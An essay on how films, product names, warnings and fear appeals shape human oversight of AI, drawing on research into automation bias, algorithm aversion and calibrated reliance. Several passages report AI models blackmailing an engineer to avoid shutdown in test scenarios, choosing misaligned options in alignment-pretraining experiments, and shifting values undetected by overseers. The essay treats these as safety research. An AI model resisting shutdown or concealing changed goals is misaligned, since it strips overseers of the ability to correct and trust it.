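In one well-known case, a film made a government more watchful. In *WarGames*, a teenager connects to a military computer, mistakes it for a collection of games and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on June 4, 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

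Four days later, Reagan described the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress. None of them had seen the film, according to MEL Magazine. Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey replied that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

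The film's influence is more credible here than Disney's was on nuclear regulation. Reagan mentioned the film, asked a specific question about it and received an answer, and the directive followed. But that took 15 months, and other events may also have contributed. During the summer of 1983, a group of young people from Milwaukee broke into dozens of real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The Pentagon had also opened a computer security centre in 1981, two years before the film. According to FindLaw, a few scientists had worried about such break-ins since the earliest computer networks, and American intelligence agencies were already exploiting similar weaknesses abroad.

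So the government would probably have acted eventually, and the film may have made it act sooner, but the film had less influence on what the government did. Kaplan (2016), whose history of cyber war is the source of most versions of the story, reports that the directive's main author was a former analyst at the National Security Agency. The directive put that agency in charge of securing the country's computers, including private ones. Congress objected to giving a spy agency so much power at home and passed a law overriding the directive.

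### Films and opinion about autonomous weapons

Presidents rarely see a film and then ask a general about it, so films may more often influence governments through public opinion. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and journalists often illustrate the subject with pictures from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter pointed out in Good Authority that many people assumed such images affected the debate, but hardly anyone had tested whether they did.

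In an earlier survey of 1,000 Americans, Carpenter found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 26% favoured them. In their 2018 experiment, Young and Carpenter reminded some participants of science fiction before asking about the weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed, and the reminder strengthened that relationship. The reminder seems to have mattered mainly to people who already knew the films.

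Only the reminder was randomly assigned, not people's viewing habits, so people who dislike armed robots for other reasons may remember more films about them. In Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support for the weapons also rose when he presented them as more necessary. Neither result shows that public opinion changed any government's policy.

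### Can a law make people watch carefully?

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as a risk for people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of the risk of automation bias.

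These rules do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as their start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start them on December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness alone will probably achieve little, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Article 14 has a more concrete rule for some systems that identify people by their faces or other features, requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulation followed a faulty computer about as often as people working alone. Those crews worked together, however, and people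 who check separately may do better if neither knows the other's answer.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. Agencies justify using a risky algorithm by promising that a person will review its decisions. Research shows that people are bad at such reviews, so the promise makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it much safer. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer. In Green's view, then, saying there is "a human in the loop" can itself be a reassuring depiction.

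The strength of this argument depends on what an agency would have done without the promise of a reviewer. Suppose an algorithm makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 benefit decisions and a reviewer catches 400 of them, leaving 1,600. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewer has prevented 400 errors. But if the agency would otherwise have kept an older process that made 1,000 errors, the promise has led to 600 extra ones.

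Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. Some replies accept his diagnosis but are more hopeful about human overseers. Johann Laux (2023) suggests designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, for example by having them decide in groups, limiting their terms and letting others review their work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers can be effective if they have enough power to intervene, enough information about the system, self-control and suitable intentions.

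These replies explain what good oversight would require, but they don't measure how many errors such overseers would catch. Until someone does, Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable. An agency could easily provide some of that evidence by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many its reviewers find. But the public review he proposes could have the same weakness he criticizes in human oversight, if people assume an approved algorithm is safe and stop checking it.

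### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. The order says the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). Politico described the change as an effort to rebrand AI amid calls to rein in its development (cited in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*).

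The order did not change which systems the law covers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Agencies have adopted the new term unevenly, and some use both terms on the same web page. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the old term.

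Nobody appears to have tested how the new name affects oversight. The closest evidence comes from *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), which found that calling a system "AI" instead of a "computer" changes people's opinions of it. The study did not include "superintelligence" among its ten terms, and its participants were members of the public, not inspectors, who gave opinions instead of checking anything.

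Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Calling AI "Super Intelligence" praises its abilities, and in Sato and colleagues' analysis, trust in performance was the kind of trust associated with less looking. But "superintelligence" already meant an intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jason Blazakis points out that the word suggests utopia to some people and doomsday to others. Trump has also said that the technology "might be too super" at times and people need to be a little careful with it.

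The older meaning could also cause confusion about policy. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would cover spam filters. If officials hear the same word used for a spam filter and for a system more capable than any human, the word is less useful for deciding which one needs close inspection.

Light regulation under the new name would not show that the name caused it. As with nuclear power in the 1950s, enthusiasm for the technology could explain both the friendly language and the lenient policy. Hendrix notes that Trump was already considering "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, while signing an order against state AI laws. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that when the White House announced the new name, the vice president praised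 the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An experimenter could test the name's effect separately by giving several hundred government purchasing officers the same file on an AI product, changing only the name, and asking how many tests they would require before buying it.

AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the administration on the same day as the order. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord nonbinding. In early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

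These commitments could add real oversight, which would give officials and the public good reason to worry less. They could also reassure people before any auditor has found or fixed anything. The announced deadlines cover when the companies should hire auditors, but not whether the auditors will publish their findings.

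## Do frightening depictions produce better oversight?

Warnings about one particular car made drivers watch it more closely, but nobody appears to have shown that frightening stories about AI in general have the same effect. Research on forecasts, alarms and health campaigns suggests that such stories could make oversight worse. Frightened people may abandon systems that work, stop listening to warnings, look for the wrong failures or decide that nothing can be done.

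### Abandoning a system after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on disuse. The first had 361 people predict how well business students had done on their course. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

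The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. In the first, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on it and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet people who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 out of 5, while people who hadn't seen its predictions rated theirs at about 3.1. Seeing their own larger errors did not noticeably lower people's confidence in themselves.

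People rejected the model less readily when its advantage was larger. In an experiment with 1,036 people who ranked US states by number of airline passengers, the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.15 between having seen both sets of predictions and rejecting the model, compared with 0.38 in the first experiment. The tasks differed in other ways, but people seem to have given the model some credit for its accuracy, though not enough.

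Later research suggests the aversion is easier to overcome than it first appeared. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions slightly. In one experiment, about three quarters chose the model when they could make small changes to its predictions, compared with about a third when they had to accept them unchanged.

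People don't always prefer a human to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results and found that people responded less favourably to AI by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a small difference that varied a lot with the context. *AI aversion or appreciation?* combined 163 studies and found that people preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than a person and the task didn't call for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives the example of predicting a product's sales. A film about a murderous but brilliant machine might therefore put few people off using AI, because it doesn't cast doubt on the machine's abilities.

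The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had seen the model make mistakes, but nobody had tried to frighten them. The results apply most directly to news stories that report an AI system's errors without mentioning how often people make the same ones. The participants also had to choose between the model and their own judgment, and couldn't use the model and check it. Someone who stops using a system avoids its errors, but they aren't overseeing it and won't find out if it improves.

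### Warnings without events

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used the term "false-alarm effect" for the credibility a warning loses when the threatened event doesn't happen. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine people in ten responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. Those among them who heard the least reliable alarm would have ignored about three quarters of the real emergencies if they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones.

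Hospitals have the same problem. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the more slowly they responded to the next one.

Tornado warnings are more like public warnings about AI, because they reach people who aren't operating equipment. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different records of false warnings. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher.

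Ignoring a source after several false alarms can be reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks a commentator is equally likely to be reliable or alarmist, and that half of a reliable commentator's warnings come true, compared with 5% of an alarmist's. After three warnings that don't come true, the listener should lower the chance that the commentator is reliable from 50% to about 13%, and the chance that the next warning will come true from 28% to about 11%.

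This calculation works only for warnings that events could already have proved wrong. A tornado warning expires within the hour, but when the warning is that AI could cause a catastrophe within decades, a year without one is weak evidence against it. A warning can also look false because people heeded it and fixed the problem. Still, people who have heard many predictions of disaster may not keep track of which ones had a date.

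### Are robot uprisings the wrong thing to worry about?

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) argues that "false fears may misdirect public debate". It draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, and its authors include Cave and Dihal, who classified the hopes and fears in stories about AI. The report warns that implausible humanoid robots could overshadow existing problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. These problems are harder to turn into a gripping story. The report adds that false fears could lead governments to overregulate, or to spend time on rules for things that don't need any.

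The argument also applies to individual users. A viewer who has learned from films that dangerous machines are hostile may look for signs of hostility, but a chatbot that politely invents a legal citation shows none. The people who ignored a warning that a harmless chatbot was manipulative lost little by doing so.

However, the Royal Society's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), called for more varied portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology", not mainly to make people check AI more accurately. More confidence is an improvement only if people have too little. According to the report, some workshop participants thought that frightening images of nuclear power had encouraged the people who worked on it to take safety seriously.

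The uprising stories have also become less far-fetched. In 2018 the report said that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all. By 2025, Anthropic had found that in fictional test scenarios, AI models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses these scenarios. A film about a machine that resists being switched off was a poor guide to the software of 2018, but it is a better guide to what safety researchers test for now. Most users are still far more likely to get a wrong answer from an AI than to be blackmailed by one.

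People who take severe risks from AI seriously think alarm is proportionate. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near that, a calm public underestimates the risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responds to a *Nature* editorial that called such talk fearmongering. Price argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously, and asks why they can't care about both short-term and long-term risks.

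Experts disagree about what people get wrong about catastrophic risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception. One said that people rule out a catastrophe as impossible, and another said that people expect it to come from rogue AI when it could come from slow harm to society.

A person can be appropriately worried about future AI systems without knowing how often today's chatbots get a dosage wrong. Regulators have to consider both future risks and current errors, so it matters whether worrying about one makes people neglect the other.

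### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people to test how news headlines about AI affect perceptions of risk. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that read no headlines, participants read five with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Everyone then rated several risks.

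The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
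| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

When the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, they found that the "unclear" results could easily be due to chance. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. People still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they read.

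The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, concludes in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that worries about AI tend to go together. The first experiment supports this, because extinction headlines also raised concern about immediate harm, but the third leaves it uncertain. The safer conclusion is that a few frightening headlines don't noticeably reduce concern about present harms.

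These results don't settle whether extinction stories distract institutions. A person can rate every risk highly, but a committee with ten hours of hearings has to divide them among the risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Even if these shifted, it would be hard to show that fear of extinction was the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in both investment and fear.

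### Does fear lead to action or resignation?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus. More frightening leaflets made students more concerned but did little to change how many got vaccinated. Some leaflets also included a specific plan, with a campus map showing the health centre and advice on fitting a visit into the week. About 28% of the students given a plan got the vaccine, compared with 3% of those without one.

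Fear appeals work on average. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people and found an effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the threat. But Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) looked only at experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence that they could deal with it, and found that the threat changed behaviour only when that confidence was high.

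Stories about a machine uprising may show a hero destroying the machine, but they rarely give viewers anything to do in their own lives. Participants in the Royal Society's workshops raised a similar concern about climate change, and the report warns that distant threats can leave people feeling powerless or uninvolved.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action on AI. They tested messages with 1,063 people and found that concern rose more in response to messages about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They wanted to mobilize people politically, which is different from getting them to check a chatbot's answers.

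Fear therefore seems most likely to improve checking when people know how to check. The wary drivers in the simulator knew how to take over the car because they had just practised it. No one appears to have run a comparable experiment on chatbot users by frightening them, showing half of them how to verify an answer and counting the errors they caught.

### What language models learn from stories about AI

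A separate argument for friendly stories concerns their effect on language models rather than on people. A language model learns by predicting text, including film plots, news and research papers about dangerous AI. A model asked to act as an AI assistant may behave as those texts suggest an AI would.

The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* gives an early version of this idea, suggesting that more diverse stories could affect the "language and data" used to build AI. In March 2025, the AI researcher Alexander Turner worried in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that people's predictions of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers don't want, could help to cause it. He thought the mechanism was probably real but told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical".

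Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on the same kind of internet text, varying only what it contained about AI. Some versions got extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios, such as deciding whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to itself, and counted how often it chose the misaligned option.

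| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The difference persisted after the researchers trained the models to be helpful and safe assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Even the version with bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, but bad examples had a lasting effect if the researchers added them only late in training.

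Friendly fiction had much less effect than the other documents. Tice and colleagues tried more than 5,000 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI character, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Most of the text in these stories was plot and scenery. The documents that worked described an AI facing a serious choice and explained why it rejected the bad option. They were also more like the test questions, which may account for much of their advantage.

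Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, had more success with fiction. They generated stories in which an AI character acts according to the company's constitution, a document that describes how its Claude models should behave. The stories described the character's reasons as well as its actions, and they were not about blackmail. The stories, together with other documents about the constitution, reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. The researchers think Claude probably learned its bad expectations of AI from science fiction, but they didn't test that directly. They also don't know whether any story about a kind AI would have worked as well.

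These effects can also be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on documents about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter, even when that costs more. After further training on examples where the charter and profit favoured the same ship, the model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where they conflicted. Changing 164 of the 8,192 later examples to favour profit reduced that rate to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so an overseer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

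### Can one story serve both the model and its overseers?

A story that is good for training a model could be bad for the people who oversee it. The documents that helped most repeatedly show AI behaving well under pressure, and a person who read thousands of them might conclude that AI doesn't need watching. The reverse problem may be more serious. Reports of AI failures help people decide what to check but might also teach models to fail, so someone worried about training data could ask researchers and journalists to publish fewer.

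Developers can avoid most of this conflict because they choose their models' training data. Tice and colleagues generated about 15 million documents for training, and the public doesn't need to see such documents. Developers can also remove frightening texts from the training data, or label them, while leaving them available to people. Transformer describes both options.

A single film would also make up very little of the training data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the added 1% was about 5.5 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). A screenplay has perhaps 30,000, so it would take more than 180,000 screenplays to match that. Reviews and online discussion give a famous film a larger share, but the training argument is still a weak reason to make robots in films friendlier.

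Some stories about friendly AI, such as *The Gifted*, in which the AI is apparently unsupervised, might be bad for both viewers and AI models. Viewers could learn that a kind AI needs no checking, and a model could learn that good intentions justify doing things to people without telling them.

A story could probably serve both models and human audiences if its AI character meant well, made mistakes and helped people find them. For example, an AI that manages a hospital's drug orders might get a dose wrong, and a pharmacist might notice during a routine check. The AI could hide the records to avoid being shut down, but it hands them over and explains why the hospital needs to see them. A model trained on this story would get an example of a high-stakes choice with the reasons for it, much like the documents that worked. A human audience would see a capable, well-meaning machine make an error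 that only checking caught. Asimov's robot stories already do some of this.

Nobody appears to have tested the same stories on both AI models and people. Researchers could add a few thousand such stories to a model's training data and measure its behaviour, then have people read some of them and count how many planted errors those readers catch the next day.

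## What would a calibrated public account of AI look like?

A public account of AI, such as an advertisement, label, news report or on-screen notice, is calibrated if people who have seen it rely on the system when it is right and check or override it when it is wrong. Because this definition concerns behaviour, even an accurate account can fail. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, for example, found that truthful but one-sided materials left drivers overconfident. Nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so a good account has to help people work out where errors are likely.

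### Two rates that can move in opposite directions

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, ten of which use measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023. Participants answer a question alone, see an AI's advice and answer again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

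Suppose a person and a chatbot disagree on 50 questions, each with two possible answers. The chatbot is right on 40 and the person on 10. The person then sees an advertisement that makes them trust the chatbot more.

| | Before the advertisement | After the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the chatbot's right answer (40 cases) | 24 (60%) | 36 (90%) |
| Keeps their own right answer (10 cases) | 7 (70%) | 3 (30%) |
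| Right answers in total | 31 | 39 |

The advertisement made this person much worse at resisting wrong advice, but they still ended up with more right answers because the chatbot was usually right. If it had been right in only ten of the 50 disagreements, the same change in trust would have cut their right answers from 34 to 21. Even with the table's numbers, where the person gains 12 right answers and loses four, the advertisement does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

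Simply raising or lowering trust tends to improve one rate and worsen the other. To improve both, an account has to help people tell good output from bad.

The two rates leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, and they require people to form their own answer before seeing the AI's, which many chatbot users never do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes that people have made their own prediction, but it adds a useful benchmark, the best performance anyone could achieve by combining that prediction with the AI's recommendation. People who reach the benchmark and still make errors need better information, because they are already using what they have as well as possible.

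Researchers could plant errors in chatbot answers and record which answers ordinary users check. They could adapt the scoring from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), where participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. Under that rule, neither trusting every answer nor distrusting every answer scores well if right and wrong answers are equally common.

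The research on names, introductions and automation suggests four requirements for a calibrated account, each of which researchers could test.

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| It states reliability by task | Readers expect more errors on the tasks where the system makes more |
| It gives limits as much prominence as abilities | As many readers can name the main limit as the main ability |
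| It shows failures instead of only mentioning them | Readers catch more planted failures of the kind they have seen |
| It names a specific act of checking | Readers perform the check, and do so more often when the output is wrong |

### Reliability by task, with limits in plain view

*Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (2018) shows why one overall rating isn't enough. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues asked 106 employees of a Dutch government ministry how much they trusted partially automated cars to handle 12 situations. The employees then drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, with an expert beside them to explain the car.

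On a five-point scale, average trust in the car's ability to keep its lane and distance in ordinary motorway traffic rose from 4.21 to 4.62. Trust in its handling of motorway curves fell from 3.63 to 2.81, after most drivers had felt a car stray out of its lane. Both changes brought trust closer to what the cars could do. Averaging the two ratings would have hidden this improvement and suggested only that drivers had become slightly warier.

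Trust in the car's response to a deer also fell, from 2.69 to 2.20, although no driver had encountered one. The drivers may have generalized from other limits, or the expert may have told them about this one. Walker and colleagues had no comparison group that only drove or only listened, and they measured stated trust instead of where drivers looked. A short drive doesn't always correct people's beliefs, either. Many of the differences in understanding between the AAA Foundation's two groups of drivers persisted after the drive.

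For a chatbot, the equivalent would be separate error rates for tasks such as summarizing a document, finding a legal citation and reading a chart. Hospitals have a precedent in the "model facts" label, a one-page summary of what a medical prediction tool does, how accurate it is and when not to use it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) credits these labels with improving calibration among clinicians. However, the 2020 article by Mark Sendak and colleagues that introduced the label only proposed it and didn't test whether clinicians who read it catch more errors.

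Equal prominence is harder to define than a list of error rates. A company could print its warnings in the same type size as its claims and still distract viewers from them with an exciting video. A better measure is what people remember. If 80% of viewers can say what an advertised chatbot does but only 15% can say where it often fails, the advertisement is unbalanced, whatever is in the small print. Google's Gouda advertisement would probably have failed this test.

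*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged a language model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* summarizes research suggesting that explanations are more useful when they show where the AI might fail.

### Training with real failures

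Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing failures makes people more careful than hearing about them. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with help from a computerized aid that diagnosed faults. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that the aid might fail. In the later test, those who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

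Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, repeated the experiment with a different kind of failure, in which the aid sometimes failed to report a fault. All participants, mostly male engineering students, were warned to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both.

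In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to catch it before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The groups were tiny (the percentages imply eight people out of ten and two out of 11), but a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such experiments. Students who had experienced failures had also checked the system's readings more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the others.

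The difference disappeared at the next silent failure, which 22% of the warned group and 18% of the experienced group missed. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure during the test what they hadn't learned from the warning. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affected people strongly.

But the benefit was narrow. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and those who had seen it stay silent were no less likely to do so. In the earlier experiment, people who had seen wrong diagnoses did not watch more closely for silent failures either. A chatbot user who has caught an invented citation may therefore be no more careful about a wrong total in a spreadsheet.

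More checking would not have prevented some of the errors, because about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. This fits the more pessimistic conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Exposure to failures seems to make people check more often, but it doesn't guarantee that they will understand what they see.

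Seeing a failure in a film or news story also differs from training, because the students made decisions at the controls and learned that they had missed something, whereas a viewer watches someone else do it. The evidence best supports a short exercise inside the product. A new user could read five answers, choose which to trust and then learn that one contained a false citation. This matters because people don't begin as sceptics. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on an AI adviser in the first conversations, and relied on it less only when they received evidence that it was wrong. In another experiment by the same team, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

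### When a language model expresses uncertainty

An AI system could also flag its own doubtful answers, but this is useful only if the flagged answers are more likely to be wrong than the rest. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and flags 20 as uncertain. If eight of the wrong answers are among those 20, a user can catch eight errors by checking only the flagged answers. If the chatbot flags 20 answers at random, the same effort catches two errors on average.

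Experiments on hedged AI answers have had mixed results. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, in some cases with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers themselves. Less personal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. By contrast, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

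Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared several approaches in one experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. Accurate answers could earn them a bonus of up to a fifth of their pay.

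Some participants saw ordinary advice, while others saw advice with a standing disclaimer telling them to verify it, advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or reasoning without a stated answer. The changes reduced reliance on bad advice but generally on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to choose between their own answer and the model's, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. Leaving out the answer helped people stick with their own correct judgments on both tasks, but they needed significantly more time.

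Small differences in how uncertainty is presented can make people check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments increased people's agreement with the AI. When the markings instead showed uncertain relations between pieces of information, people clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. They may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking, which would be reasonable only if the markings were very reliable.

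People can learn what a confidence score means if they find out which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was and predicted whether its answer was correct. They improved with practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when high confidence meant it was more likely to be wrong. A company that displays confidence scores but never shows users the outcomes therefore omits the information they need to interpret the scores.

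### A specific act of checking

Advice to "verify important information" is more useful when it includes specific steps. For a legal citation, those would be to open the case and find the sentence that supports the claim. Likewise, far more students got vaccinated when the tetanus leaflets came with a specific plan.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when the sources give the answer little support. A reader who trusts an answer more because it has links, but opens none of them, has not checked whether the sources support it. So it would be better to measure whether people find the supporting passage than whether they notice that an answer has sources.

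Some products could require users to take a step before seeing the AI's advice, instead of only recommending one. Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. Psychologists call such requirements cognitive forcing. People liked the more demanding designs less, so a company with competitors has a reason to leave them out.

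### Three ways to describe one test

*Humanity's First Exam*, a test that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, shows how accurate figures can support very different messages. The researchers gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

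The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

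Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that would seem absurd, so these error rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. But everyday users also ask much harder questions.

The earlier example can be used to compare the effects of different messages. In it, a check takes two minutes, an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes, and checking saves time on average when more than 3.3% of answers are wrong. If 3% of answers are wrong overall, half the questions involve pictures, and those questions account for 73% of the errors, then the error rate is about 4.4% for pictures and 1.6% for text.

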